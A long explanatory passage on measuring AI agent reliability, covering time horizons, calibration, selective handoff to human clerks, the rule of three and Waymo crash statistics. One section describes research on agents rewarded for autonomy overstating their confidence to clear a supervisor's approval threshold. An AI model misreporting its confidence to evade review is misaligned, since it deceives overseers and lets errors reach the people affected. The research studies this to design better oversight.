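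Rabanser and colleagues argue against assuming that agents will become reliable simply as they improve. They accept that an agent with 100% accuracy is also perfectly consistent, but current agents are far from that, and two agents with the same success rate can fail in very different ways, as Agents A and B do.

It is less clear how accurate an agent must be before the pattern of its errors stops mattering. In *New Paper*, an essay on the preprint, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan put the threshold for high-stakes autonomous work between 99.9% and 99.999%, and they doubt that agents based on language models are on track to reach it. This is their judgement, not a measurement. The threshold for refunds is probably lower. At 99% accuracy, the agent would make 10 errors a day, compared with 50 for a clerk who had time to decide every request. The firm might accept 10 unpredictable errors if none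 was very expensive.

The claim that reliability lags behind success rate also depends on how one compares the two scales. Across the 15 agents on the dashboard, success rates run from 16.7% to 80.0% and overall reliability from 0.69 to 0.87. Reliability covers a much narrower range, but its distance from a perfect score shrinks by more than half, from 0.31 to 0.13, mostly because of better predictability. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan note that if the trend in their preprint continued in a straight line, agents would be perfectly reliable within three years. They don't expect this, because they think going from 90% to 99% reliability is about as hard as going from 99% to 99.9%. The data cover too short a period to settle whether the trend will stay linear.

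People also sometimes want variety. A brainstorming tool that produced the same ideas every time would be consistent but nearly useless. Rabanser and colleagues reply that users can drop or give less weight to any metric that conflicts with their purpose. The refund firm would want the same request to get the same decision every time, but might not care what order the agent opened the files in, unless an auditor had to follow its steps.

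The criticism that the evidence is thin is harder to answer, and Rabanser and colleagues mostly concede it. Their two benchmarks cover a small part of what agents do, and with only 26 τ-bench tasks, each one counts for almost four percentage points. The researchers tested each benchmark with just one scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools, and another scaffold could have produced different results. They also used GPT-4o to judge violations, so the safety scores depend on that model's reliability. They plan to test more scaffolds and have people validate the safety scores. They did choose the metrics before running the experiments, so they couldn't pick the ones that made reliability look worst.

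### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

METR, a research organisation in Berkeley, California, uses the time horizon to measure how long a job an agent can handle. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to work that would take a person two hours, though the model may finish it much faster or slower.

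Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes how METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is the task length at which the model's predicted chance of success is 50%. METR has people do the tasks to find out how long they take, and runs each model about eight times on each task. It then fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also reports an 80% horizon, which is far shorter than the 50% horizon because a longer task gives an agent more chances to go wrong. An agent that gets each step right 93% of the time will complete a ten-step job about half the time. It will complete a job at least 80% of the time only if the job has three steps or fewer.

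METR's curve uses time instead of steps. It is a logistic curve, so each halving of a task's length multiplies the odds of success by a fixed factor. Suppose the factor is two. At the 50% horizon the odds are 1 to 1. An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1, which takes two halvings, so the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. A 99% success rate means odds of 99 to 1, so the 99% horizon is 1/99 of the 50% horizon. A model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would then have an 80% horizon of 3 hours and a 99% horizon of about 7 minutes. The actual factor has to come from the test results, and a smaller one would widen the gaps.

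The 80% horizon is also less informative than it looks. It is not fully independent of the 50% horizon, because both come from a fitted curve with only two adjustable numbers (METR, 2026). If a model begins to solve some very long tasks, the curve becomes flatter, and the 80% horizon can fall even though the model has become no worse at short tasks.

The curve may also be the wrong shape. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems with a more flexible curve. It found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks taking 2 minutes, but that difficulty rose steadily outside that range. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. So a horizon that doubles at a steady rate does not necessarily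 mean AI is progressing at a steady rate.

### Horizons in 2026

The original paper estimated a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3. It found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives later estimates of 3 hours for GPT-5 (released in August 2025) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (released in February 2026). In May 2026, Claude Mythos Preview reached roughly 16 hours. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* (Faster, Please!) describes this as the upper edge of METR's range.

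These recent values are rough. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the test has few very long tasks and that METR often had to guess how long people would take on them. The model also solved some of the hardest tasks, so it was difficult to find the task length at which it would usually fail. Lee quotes a METR researcher who called the measurement "extremely noisy".

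METR revised its set of tasks in January 2026 and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models (METR, 2026). Most of the new estimates fell within the old confidence intervals, so the measure seems fairly stable where there are enough tasks of the right length.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published a larger revision in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), it added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that required judgement than at coding. Models also designed new tests of AI for METR's staff, who considered none of them useful.

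Real work can also be harder than a test task that takes the same amount of time. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin points to differences that METR itself had listed: software scores all the test tasks, none involves working with other agents, and very few penalise mistakes. The last difference matters for delegation, because an agent that can try again after an error has an easier job than one that has already paid the wrong customer.

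OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October, the success rate of the company's agents on internal research tasks rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. So in October the agents still failed on more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks, eight months after a competitor's model had reached a 50% horizon of about 12 hours on METR's test. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that benchmark horizons greatly overstate what AI can do in real research, and that the gap is growing.

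The comparison is imperfect, because the models, tasks and standards for success all differ, and the figures are OpenAI's own estimates. The estimates also show fast improvement, with the success rate doubling in seven months on the shorter tasks and growing faster on the longer ones. Task length was not the only thing that mattered, since OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

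This limits what a firm can learn from a published horizon. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) acknowledges that the original tasks all involved software engineering or research, and that AI capabilities vary greatly between types of task. On the simplified curve above, a model with a 12-hour horizon would succeed on more than 99% of five-minute tasks. A careful refund decision takes a clerk about five minutes, but the firm's agent gets only 90% of these decisions right. The firm could only have learned this by testing the agent on its own requests.

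## Can the system tell when it is likely to fail?

The refund agent's 100 daily errors would do much less harm if it flagged the requests it was likely to get wrong. The firm could send those to the clerk and let the agent decide the rest. Without flags, the firm has to check every decision, check some at random, or accept the errors. Rabanser and colleagues argue that people are better off with a system whose failures they can anticipate than with one that seldom fails but gives no warning. That can't always be true, since most firms would prefer one unpredictable error a day to 100 predictable ones. But if two agents are both right 90% of the time, a firm can safely give more control to the one that flags its likely errors.

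The warning is usually the agent's estimate of how likely each decision is to be right. Suppose the refund agent gives an estimate of 97% for each of 800 requests in a day and 62% for each of the other 200. It gets 24 of the 800 and 76 of the 200 wrong.

### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

Confidence calibration is how closely the system's stated confidence corresponds to its actual rate of success. The refund agent is perfectly calibrated, because it gets 97% of the 800 right and 62% of the 200. The usual measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. To calculate it, researchers sort decisions into bins by stated confidence, find the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of correct decisions, and average the gaps:

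ECE = Σ (decisions in bin ÷ all decisions) × |average confidence in bin − share correct in bin|

A perfectly calibrated system scores 0. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, warn that the score depends on how many bins researchers choose and tends to be too high in small samples.

Discrimination is how well the system's confidence separates its successes from its failures. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with a tie counting as half. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. For the refund agent, the success has the higher confidence in 65.5% of such pairs and the two tie in 31.2%, so AUROC is 0.655 + 0.312/2, or about 0.81.

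The Brier score covers both qualities. It is the average of (c − y)², where c is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a correct decision and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. The score is strictly proper, meaning a system gets its best expected score only by stating its true chance of success.

The table compares the refund agent with two others that make exactly the same decisions but state different confidence.

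| Stated confidence | ECE | AUROC | Brier score | Errors a day if 200 requests go to the clerk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97% on 800 requests, 62% on 200 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.070 | 34 |
| 99% on the same 800, 90% on the same 200 | 0.07 | 0.81 | 0.086 | 34 |
| 90% on every request | 0 | 0.50 | 0.090 | 90 |

The agent that states 90% on every request is perfectly calibrated, because it is right 90% of the time, but its confidence doesn't help the firm decide what to check. A low ECE on its own is therefore weak evidence that a system can tell when it is likely to fail.

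### Selective handoff

With selective handoff, the system acts when its confidence is above a threshold and passes everything else to a person. If the firm sets the threshold at 80%, the refund agent keeps 800 requests and makes 24 errors. The clerk handles the other 200 with 95% accuracy and makes 10 errors. The total is 34 errors, compared with 100 if the agent decided every request and 50 if the clerk did.

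If an agent reports 90% confidence on every request, the firm can't use that confidence to choose which requests to pass to a clerk. If the firm picks 200 at random, the clerk makes 10 errors on those and the agent makes 80 on the rest.

Researchers usually draw the results of selective handoff as a risk–coverage curve, which plots the system's error rate on the requests it keeps against the share it keeps. The refund agent's error rate is 10% if it keeps every request and 3% if it keeps 80% of them. The curve is flat for the agent that always states 90% confidence.

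This curve leaves out the errors of the clerk who handles the requests the agent passes on, which can mislead a cautious firm. Total errors fall from 100 to 34 as the firm passes on the 200 doubtful requests. If it also passes on the requests the agent is confident about, errors rise again, reaching 50 when the clerk decides everything, because the agent is right on 97% of those requests and the clerk is right 95% of the time.

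The total of 34 assumes that the clerk is as accurate on the doubtful requests as on the others. If those requests are also hard for people and the clerk gets only 80% of them right, the total is 64. Checking 200 requests at five minutes each would also take nearly 17 hours, so the work would need at least two clerks. Lin and colleagues add that the curve leaves out the harm from stopping partway through a task, when an agent may have left work half done or taken a step that nobody can undo. Some agents pause to ask a question instead, which also takes a person's time.

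Poor calibration is easier to repair than poor discrimination. The overconfident agent in the table ranks its requests just as well as the refund agent, but with a threshold of 80% it would pass nothing on and all 100 errors would stand. The firm can fix this by comparing the agent's stated confidence with its record and replacing "90%" with 62%, a correction known as recalibration. Recalibration doesn't help the agent that always states 90%, because it cannot separate requests that all have the same number.

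### How well agents predict their own success

Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent to rate its confidence after it finished a task. Calibration was poor in many older models and noticeably better in recent ones, especially Anthropic's Claude models. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench, the airline customer service test. On GAIA, which has more open-ended research questions, it did not improve noticeably and was worse in some of the newest models. Both measures were somewhat worse on GAIA's harder questions.

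The overall predictability score is 1 minus the Brier score, so it partly reflects the agent's accuracy. An agent that states 100% confidence on every task gets a predictability score equal to its success rate. It would appear more predictable as it improved, even though its stated confidence would be as useless as before. The separate figures for calibration and discrimination are more informative.

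The most discouraging results come from programming. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had agents attempt 100 SWE-bench Pro tasks, which require substantial changes to existing software. A second agent using the same model then inspected each finished patch and, without running the tests, estimated the chance that it was correct.

| Model | Actual success | Average estimate | AUROC |
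|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.55 |

All three models were overconfident, and their estimates barely separated good patches from bad ones. Kaddour and colleagues recalibrated GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates, which reduced their expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.42 to 0.01, but the estimates ranked the patches no better than before.

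The estimates separated successes from failures slightly better when the agent made them before a patch existed. These early estimates had an AUROC of 0.62 for GPT-5.2-Codex, 0.53 for Gemini and 0.64 for Claude. With only 100 tasks, none of the differences between early and later estimates was statistically significant, but all were in the same direction. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that seeing a plausible patch makes the agent more confident. In one task involving a web browser's dark mode, the agent estimated a 45% chance of success before the work began and correctly named the main risk. After seeing the patch, the reviewing agent put the chance at 82%, but the patch failed.

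Telling the reviewing agent to look for bugs reduced the share of failed patches that it rated at 70% or higher from 72% to 45%, but raised the cost of each review from 23 cents to 52. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the instruction lowered the estimates for good and bad patches about equally, so the firm could have got the same benefit from recalibration. For the other two models, it lowered the estimates more for bad patches than for good ones, but again the difference was not significant.

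How overconfident the models look depends partly on how hard the tasks are, and these were hard. An average estimate of 73% is far too high for an agent that succeeds 35% of the time, but it would be too low for the refund agent. Mistakes in a benchmark's answer key can also make an agent look overconfident, because its confident, correct answers are marked wrong. Rabanser and colleagues found that predictability improved for almost every agent when they dropped the faulty τ-bench tasks.

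Other evidence also shows overconfidence but is less negative about using confidence to rank tasks. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) tested three ways of asking agents for their confidence, and in all three the stated confidence consistently exceeded the success rate. The paper suggests that agents tend to justify an action they have already committed to instead of criticising it. It concludes that the confidence numbers are useful for ranking tasks but need recalibrating before anyone reads them as probabilities.

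### Confidence during a long task

An agent that states its confidence at every step might let the firm intervene before a task goes wrong. Kaddour and colleagues tested this by asking agents for their confidence a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through each task. Confidence fell as the work went on in 97% of Claude's tasks and 71% of GPT-5.2-Codex's. But it fell by about as much on tasks that succeeded as on those that failed, so the drop was almost no use as a warning.

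Lin and colleagues found the opposite drift. They had a language model from 2024 answer 300 questions that required several searches, and state at each step how likely its final answer was to be right. Its estimates were about 17 percentage points too low at the first step and 32 points too high at the sixth, though only 15 runs lasted that long. Averaging over all steps hid much of this because the early underestimates and late overestimates partly cancelled out. A firm that wants to use such estimates to stop agents midway would have to check calibration separately at each step.

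Multiplying an agent's confidence in each step doesn't reliably give its confidence in the whole task, because the steps may depend on each other. Lin and colleagues give the example of two steps that each succeed half the time. Multiplying gives 25%, but if both steps need the same coin toss to land heads, they succeed or fail together and the true figure is 50%. If one needs heads and the other needs tails, it is 0%. In both cases, 50% confidence in each step is perfectly calibrated. Real agents have the same problem, since an agent that misreads a complaint at the start will probably get several later steps wrong as a result.

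Developers can also train an agent to give better estimates. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) used a proper scoring rule to reward agents for how well the confidence they stated at each step matched the eventual outcome. In its tests, this made a weak agent's confidence a reliable early signal of success or failure. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) instead trained a simple model to predict success from measurable features of the agent's whole run, without asking the agent. Lin and colleagues report that its tests covered eight benchmarks and included kinds of task the model had not been trained on. Both methods need finished tasks with known outcomes, which a refund firm could get from its random checks.

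### Machine self-confidence

Some robots can calculate their chances more directly, because their software contains an explicit model of the task. Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, use this to develop machine self-confidence, a system's assessment of its own knowledge and of its ability to carry out a task. They divide it into five factors:

- outcome assessment: whether the plan is likely to produce an acceptable result
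- solver quality: whether the planning software is good enough for the task
- model quality: whether the system's model of the world is accurate
- alignment quality: whether its objectives match what the user wants
- past experience: how it has done on comparable tasks

Israelsen and colleagues show how to compute outcome assessment and solver quality for a system that plans with a Markov decision process. This is a mathematical model that lists the system's possible situations, the actions available in each, the probability of every possible next situation, and the reward for each action. A delivery robot with such a model could simulate its route 1,000 times before setting off. If it arrived within an hour in 700 of the simulations, its confidence should be high for a user who needs it to do so half the time and low for one who needs it to do so 95% of the time. The user or the designer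 sets this standard, and the system calculates its confidence from how far its expected results exceed or fall short of the standard.

This kind of self-assessment gives a reason for doubt as well as a number. A user could choose an easier route if the outcome assessment is poor, or give the robot more time to plan if solver quality is poor. However, the simulated success rate is only as accurate as the model used in the simulation. Israelsen and colleagues include model quality for that reason, but they leave it and two other factors for later work. The refund agent is further from meeting the requirements because a language model has no explicit list of situations and probabilities to simulate.

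### When confidence earns autonomy

Selective handoff gives the agent more to do when it states higher confidence. If its developers also reward it for acting without help, it may learn to overstate its confidence. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (Lovén, Do and colleagues, 2026) analyses this conflict mathematically.

In their model, an agent has a true probability p of success and reports a confidence r. A supervisor approves the action if r reaches a threshold t. The agent loses w_C × (r − p)² for inaccurate confidence, which is the Brier penalty, and gains w_A × R if the supervisor approves. R is the reward for the task, and the two weights w_C and w_A set how much calibration and autonomy matter. If p is below the threshold, the agent does better by raising its report to t whenever

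w_A × R > w_C × (t − p)²

Suppose the threshold is 90%, R is 1 and w_C is 1. If a request has a 62% chance of success, reporting 90% carries a penalty of 0.28², or 0.078, so a larger reward for autonomy makes exaggerating worthwhile. At 85%, the penalty is 0.0025, so even a small reward for autonomy distorts reports just below the threshold.

The trilemma is that no agent in this model can fully achieve helpfulness (always choosing the most valuable action), calibration and autonomy (always getting approval) together. An agent can achieve any two. It can choose the best action and report honestly, but then it must sometimes ask permission. It can choose the best action and exaggerate to get approval. Or it can report honestly and stick to safer, less useful actions that clear the threshold.

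Much of this follows from the assumptions. The model assumes that on some tasks even the best action has a chance of success below the threshold. If the agent reports that chance honestly, the supervisor withholds approval, so the agent isn't fully autonomous. The firm would not mind, because selective handoff is meant to withhold approval on such tasks. The result about incentives matters more, but it depends on the agent being rewarded for approval in training and having information about its own chances that the supervisor lacks.

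In this model, an agent is calibrated only if its report is accurate on every task. Lovén and colleagues note that the trilemma disappears under the weaker standard that ECE measures. The agent that states 90% on every refund request has an ECE of 0 and always meets a 90% threshold, so it would decide all 1,000 requests. It would make all 100 errors, and an ECE audit would not detect the problem.

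Their experiment gives limited support. They had a small open model, Qwen-2.5-7B, produce up to 32 answers to each of 100 tasks, and a program selected the answer with the highest combined payoff for calibration and clearing the threshold. With the strongest autonomy reward, the selected answers had a Brier score 41% worse than with no autonomy reward. Two other small models gave similar results. But the researchers did not train any of these models. Only the selection program applied the payoff, so the experiment shows what the incentive favours, not whether an agent would learn to follow it, which Lovén and colleagues leave open. They attribute most current overconfidence to a simpler cause, which is that people who rate answers during training tend to prefer ones that sound sure.

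One remedy is to raise the threshold to allow for exaggeration. A firm that wants to approve only requests with at least a 90% chance of success could require a reported chance of 95% if it knew that the autonomy reward was worth 0.0025, but few firms would know this figure. The remedy also stops working once the reward exceeds 0.1², or 0.01, because the threshold would have to be above 100%.

Lovén and colleagues also suggest enforcing a rule that sends doubtful tasks to a competent person, or taking the confidence estimate from a separate critic that gets no reward for autonomy. The critic has to know as much about the agent's chances of success as the agent does. Removing the incentive doesn't guarantee accuracy, since the reviewing agents in Kaddour and colleagues' study were overconfident even though they gained nothing in the test from approving a patch.

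### Unfamiliar requests

Confidence is also less trustworthy when conditions change. Lovén and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Ovadia and others, which found that machine-learning models become less well calibrated when the data differ from their training data. Recalibration doesn't prevent this, because it relies on the agent's past record.

Suppose the refund firm starts selling a new kettle, and 100 of the 800 confident requests each day are now about it. The agent still states 97% confidence on these requests but gets only 70% right. It makes 30 errors on the kettle requests and 21 on the other 700, so its confident errors rise from 24 a day to 51. None of these errors reach the clerk, who sees only the doubtful requests and may notice no change.

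The firm can catch this only by checking some of the decisions that the agent was sure about. If it rechecks a random 20 of them each day, it would find about 6 errors in ten days normally and about 13 after the kettle arrived. It might therefore take two weeks to notice the problem, and by then the agent would have made about 300 wrong decisions about the kettle. The firm could avoid most of those errors by sending every request about a new product to the clerk for the first few weeks, regardless of the agent's stated confidence.

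## How much operation without failure shows that serious failures are rare?

Rechecking 20 decisions a day can reveal an error that the refund agent makes dozens of times a week, but it is very unlikely to catch one that happens a few times a year, such as paying a fraudulent claim for 8,000 dollars. Suppose the firm would notice any loss that large, and the agent handles 30,000 requests in its first month without causing one. The firm would like to conclude that such errors are too rare to worry about.

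### The rule of three

Suppose the agent has the same chance p of a disastrous error on every request, and that one request has no effect on the next. The chance of n requests in a row without a disaster is then (1 − p)^n. A high value of p would make a clean record very unlikely, so the firm can rule it out. If it rules out every value that would give a clean record less than a 5% chance, the highest value left satisfies

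(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n independent trials with no failure is about 3/n. This is called the rule of three.

For 30,000 requests, the bound is one in 10,000. The firm gets 365,000 requests a year, so even after a month without a disaster, it could still have about 36 disastrous errors a year, which would cost nearly 300,000 dollars. This is an upper bound, and the true rate could be zero. To lower the bound to one disaster a year, the firm would need about 1.1 million requests without a disaster, which would take three years. A single disaster in the first month would raise the bound from 3/n to 4.7/n, or about 58 a year.

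A request counts towards n only if someone would have noticed a disaster on it. If the firm could find disasters only by rechecking decisions, and it rechecked 20 a day, it would have 600 trials after a month, and the bound would be one in 200, or five disasters a day.

### One catastrophic failure per billion hours

Some industries set reliability targets far stricter than a refund firm needs. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) lists several, and the rule of three gives the amount of failure-free operation needed to demonstrate each one.

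| Failure rate | Failure-free operation needed |
|---|---|
| One in 10,000 demands (the best that British nuclear guidelines let anyone assume for safety-critical software) | 30,000 demands |
| One catastrophic failure in a billion hours (critical systems on airliners) | 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years |
| One in a trillion hours (a safety processor for urban trains) | 3 trillion hours, or about 340 million years |

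The airliner target is not excessive. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a system only just met it, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one catastrophic failure of that system over 30 years, and each aircraft has many such systems. But even with 1,000 aircraft flying day and night, it would take about 340 years to demonstrate that a system meets the target.

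NASA researchers Butler and Finelli looked for a way to avoid this problem in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They started from a stricter target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. If ten copies of such a system were tested at the same time, the first failure would take about 114,000 years on average.

Fixing each bug as it appears and extrapolating from the improvement can still require very long testing, because the bugs that remain are the ones that rarely cause failures. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment, in which a program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 fixes, but finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini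 cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

Another idea is to have three teams write the program separately and let the versions vote. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two will fail together about three times in a trillion. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of one program, tested on a million inputs, failed together much more often than independence predicts. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so an input that makes one version fail is more likely to make another fail. Voting can still improve reliability, but measuring how rarely the versions fail together takes as long as testing a single system to the same standard.

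Neither paper claims that nobody can build such reliable systems. Littlewood and Strigini mention American telephone exchanges whose operating records showed that they met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year. The difficulty is knowing before a system goes into use that it will be this reliable. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that someone who starts with no opinion about a system's failure rate, and then sees it run for some time without failing, should give it only a 50% chance of running for the same time again without failing. Anyone who tests a system for 1,000 hours and then expects it to run for a million without failing must have been almost as confident of that before the test.

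Regulators have approved such systems anyway. *Design for Validation* quotes an official at Britain's Civil Aviation Authority who acknowledged that the agency could not fully verify the software of the Airbus A320, which it had certified. The aviation standard of the time called for good development practice instead of a measured failure rate. Some engineers defend this because they think regulators shouldn't demand a failure rate that nobody can demonstrate. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, reply that good practice doesn't guarantee extreme reliability, and that there is little hard evidence of how much it helps. They would rather have regulators state how confident they are, even if their confidence is low, so that the public can decide whether to accept the risk.

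Butler and Finelli allow one exception to their conclusion, for a system that acts rarely but that engineers can test quickly. If a system receives one input a day and each takes a tenth of a second to test, about 16 months of testing could show that it meets even their target. The refund agent seems to fit this exception, since the firm could run a month of old requests through it overnight, but someone also has to check whether each answer was right. At five minutes a request, checking 30,000 requests would take one clerk 2,500 hours, which is more than a year's work.

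### Where the 275 million miles come from

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applies the same calculation to cars. In 2013, driving in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles (three divided by that rate) without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars averaging 25 miles an hour around the clock would take 12.5 years to drive that far.

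This distance is a minimum, and the test is hard to pass. A car as safe as the average driver would have a 5% chance of passing. A car twice as safe would average 1.5 deaths over the distance and would pass only 22% of the time. Kalra and Paddock therefore also calculated the distance for a test that allows some deaths. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a car's death rate is 20% below the human rate, testers would need to drive it 11 billion miles.

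The calculation assumes that the human rate is known and fixed. According to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026), it has stayed between about 1.1 and 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles since 2014, and a rate of 1.4 would reduce the requirement to about 214 million miles. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025) quotes a message in which Strigini points out a more serious assumption, that the car and the way people use it don't change during the test.

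Injuries are much more common than deaths, so measuring their rate takes less driving. Kalra and Paddock's minimum for reported injuries is 3.9 million miles. At the time, Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles and been in 11 crashes, two of them with injuries. That was too little driving to compare the cars' injury rate with that of human drivers.

### Driverless cars in 2026

Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, runs a driverless ride-hailing service in several American cities. Waymo's *Safety Impact* reports 271.3 million miles without a driver up to June 2026, almost exactly the distance in Kalra and Paddock's calculation. It compares the cars' crashes with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

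| Worst outcome of the crash | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |

The counts follow from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes. The intervals account for random variation in Waymo's counts but not for uncertainty in the benchmark, so they are somewhat too narrow.

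Strong evidence shows that Waymo's cars have had far fewer injury crashes than the average driver on the same streets. They have also had fewer serious crashes, but the size of that reduction is less certain because it is based on three crashes. Waymo counts a crash as serious only after obtaining the police report, so one or two missing reports would noticeably change the estimate.

It remains unsettled whether Waymo's cars have a lower death rate than human drivers. At the 2013 national rate, human driving would have led to about three deaths over 271.3 million miles, so even no deaths over that distance would fall just short of the 95% standard. Waymo doesn't report deaths separately and says it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant result.

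Results for single cities are weaker still. Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious crashes in Atlanta because its cars had none in 8.6 million miles. By the rule of three, the true rate could be as high as 0.35 per million miles, which is above the human benchmark of 0.22. In Los Angeles, the cars had no serious crashes in 67 million miles. The upper bound there is 0.04, below the benchmark of 0.15, so the reduction is well supported.

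These are a company's figures about its own product, but they are easier to check than most. The crash counts come from reports that federal regulators require, and other researchers can download the data. A 2025 peer-reviewed paper by Waymo's researchers used the same methods on 56.7 million miles. It found 92% fewer crashes with injuries to pedestrians and 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections, according to Waymo's summary. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) covers every company that reports driverless crashes to the regulator. It has no mileage data, so it can't give crash rates, but its mix of crash types is consistent with Waymo's results.

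The human benchmark is partly an estimate. About 32% of injury crashes go unreported to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to compensate. Without that adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74%. Waymo also matches the benchmark to the parts of each city where its cars drive, but not to the time of day.

The choice of comparison group matters more, because the benchmark covers all drivers in the area, including drunk ones and those in old cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes an insurance study of 25.3 million Waymo miles that also used a stricter benchmark of human drivers in recent cars with modern safety features. Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than all drivers and 90% fewer than this group, so newer cars explain little of the difference. Waymo has no comparable crash rate for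 sober, attentive drivers, because nobody records how many miles they drive. Kalra and Paddock report that alcohol was a factor in 41% of fatal crashes. If the share were the same for serious crashes, removing the alcohol-related ones would cut the benchmark from 58 to about 34, still far above three.

None of this applies to other driverless cars. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested the open-source driving system Autoware.Universe in simulation and on a test track. It crashed about three times per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. Showing that a system is this dangerous takes very little driving, so only systems that might be safe need to be tested over long distances.

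### Why disengagements are a poor substitute

Before cars drove without anyone at the wheel, crashes were too rare to use for comparing companies' safety, so people often compared how frequently the car or its safety driver ended automated driving, which is called a disengagement. Companies can game this number, and it would be a poor indicator of safety even if they didn't.

A disengagement doesn't show whether the car would have crashed without it. Suppose two cars each drive 10,000 miles. One disengages ten times and would otherwise have crashed once, while the other disengages twice and would otherwise have crashed both times. The second car has the lower disengagement rate but is twice as dangerous. Kalra and Paddock note that developers can analyse each takeover afterwards to estimate whether it prevented a crash. That estimate is useful, but it depends on the developer's own simulation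 and judgement.

The count also depends on the safety driver. The car looks better with an inattentive driver than with a cautious one, who takes over early and often, just as the refund agent looks better when a clerk stops reading the files. Human drivers have no disengagement rate, so the figure can't be used to judge whether the car is safer than a person.

### Ways to need fewer trials

Instead of waiting three years for a million clean requests, the firm can learn from near misses, which are more common than disasters. Suppose a separate fraud check blocks 99% of the large fraudulent claims that the agent approves. If the agent approved no such claims in a month, the firm could estimate that at most one in 10,000 requests leads to such an approval and at most one in a million to a loss, or about one loss every three years. But the firm would have to know that the check blocks 99%. By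 the rule of three, that would take about 300 fraudulent approvals, all blocked by the check.

The ratio can also change when a machine replaces a person. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections than human drivers, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. With such a different mix of crashes, the number of deaths per injury may also differ. The 82% reduction in injuries is therefore encouraging evidence about deaths, but it can't replace a count of them.

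Stress tests save time by concentrating on difficult cases. If disasters happen only on requests for more than 1,000 dollars, and these make up 1% of the total, testing 30,000 of them gives as much evidence as testing three million requests from ordinary use. Robustness tests on AI agents, which add typos or faulty tools, work in a similar way. But stress tests can miss disasters that arise outside the cases they cover. Littlewood and Strigini point out that engineers can trust a mechanical part that has survived heavier loads than it will meet in use, but software tends to fail on particular combinations of events rather than under too much of some identifiable stress. Stress tests are still a good way to find faults, and those run by Liu and colleagues uncovered unsafe situations that nobody had known about.

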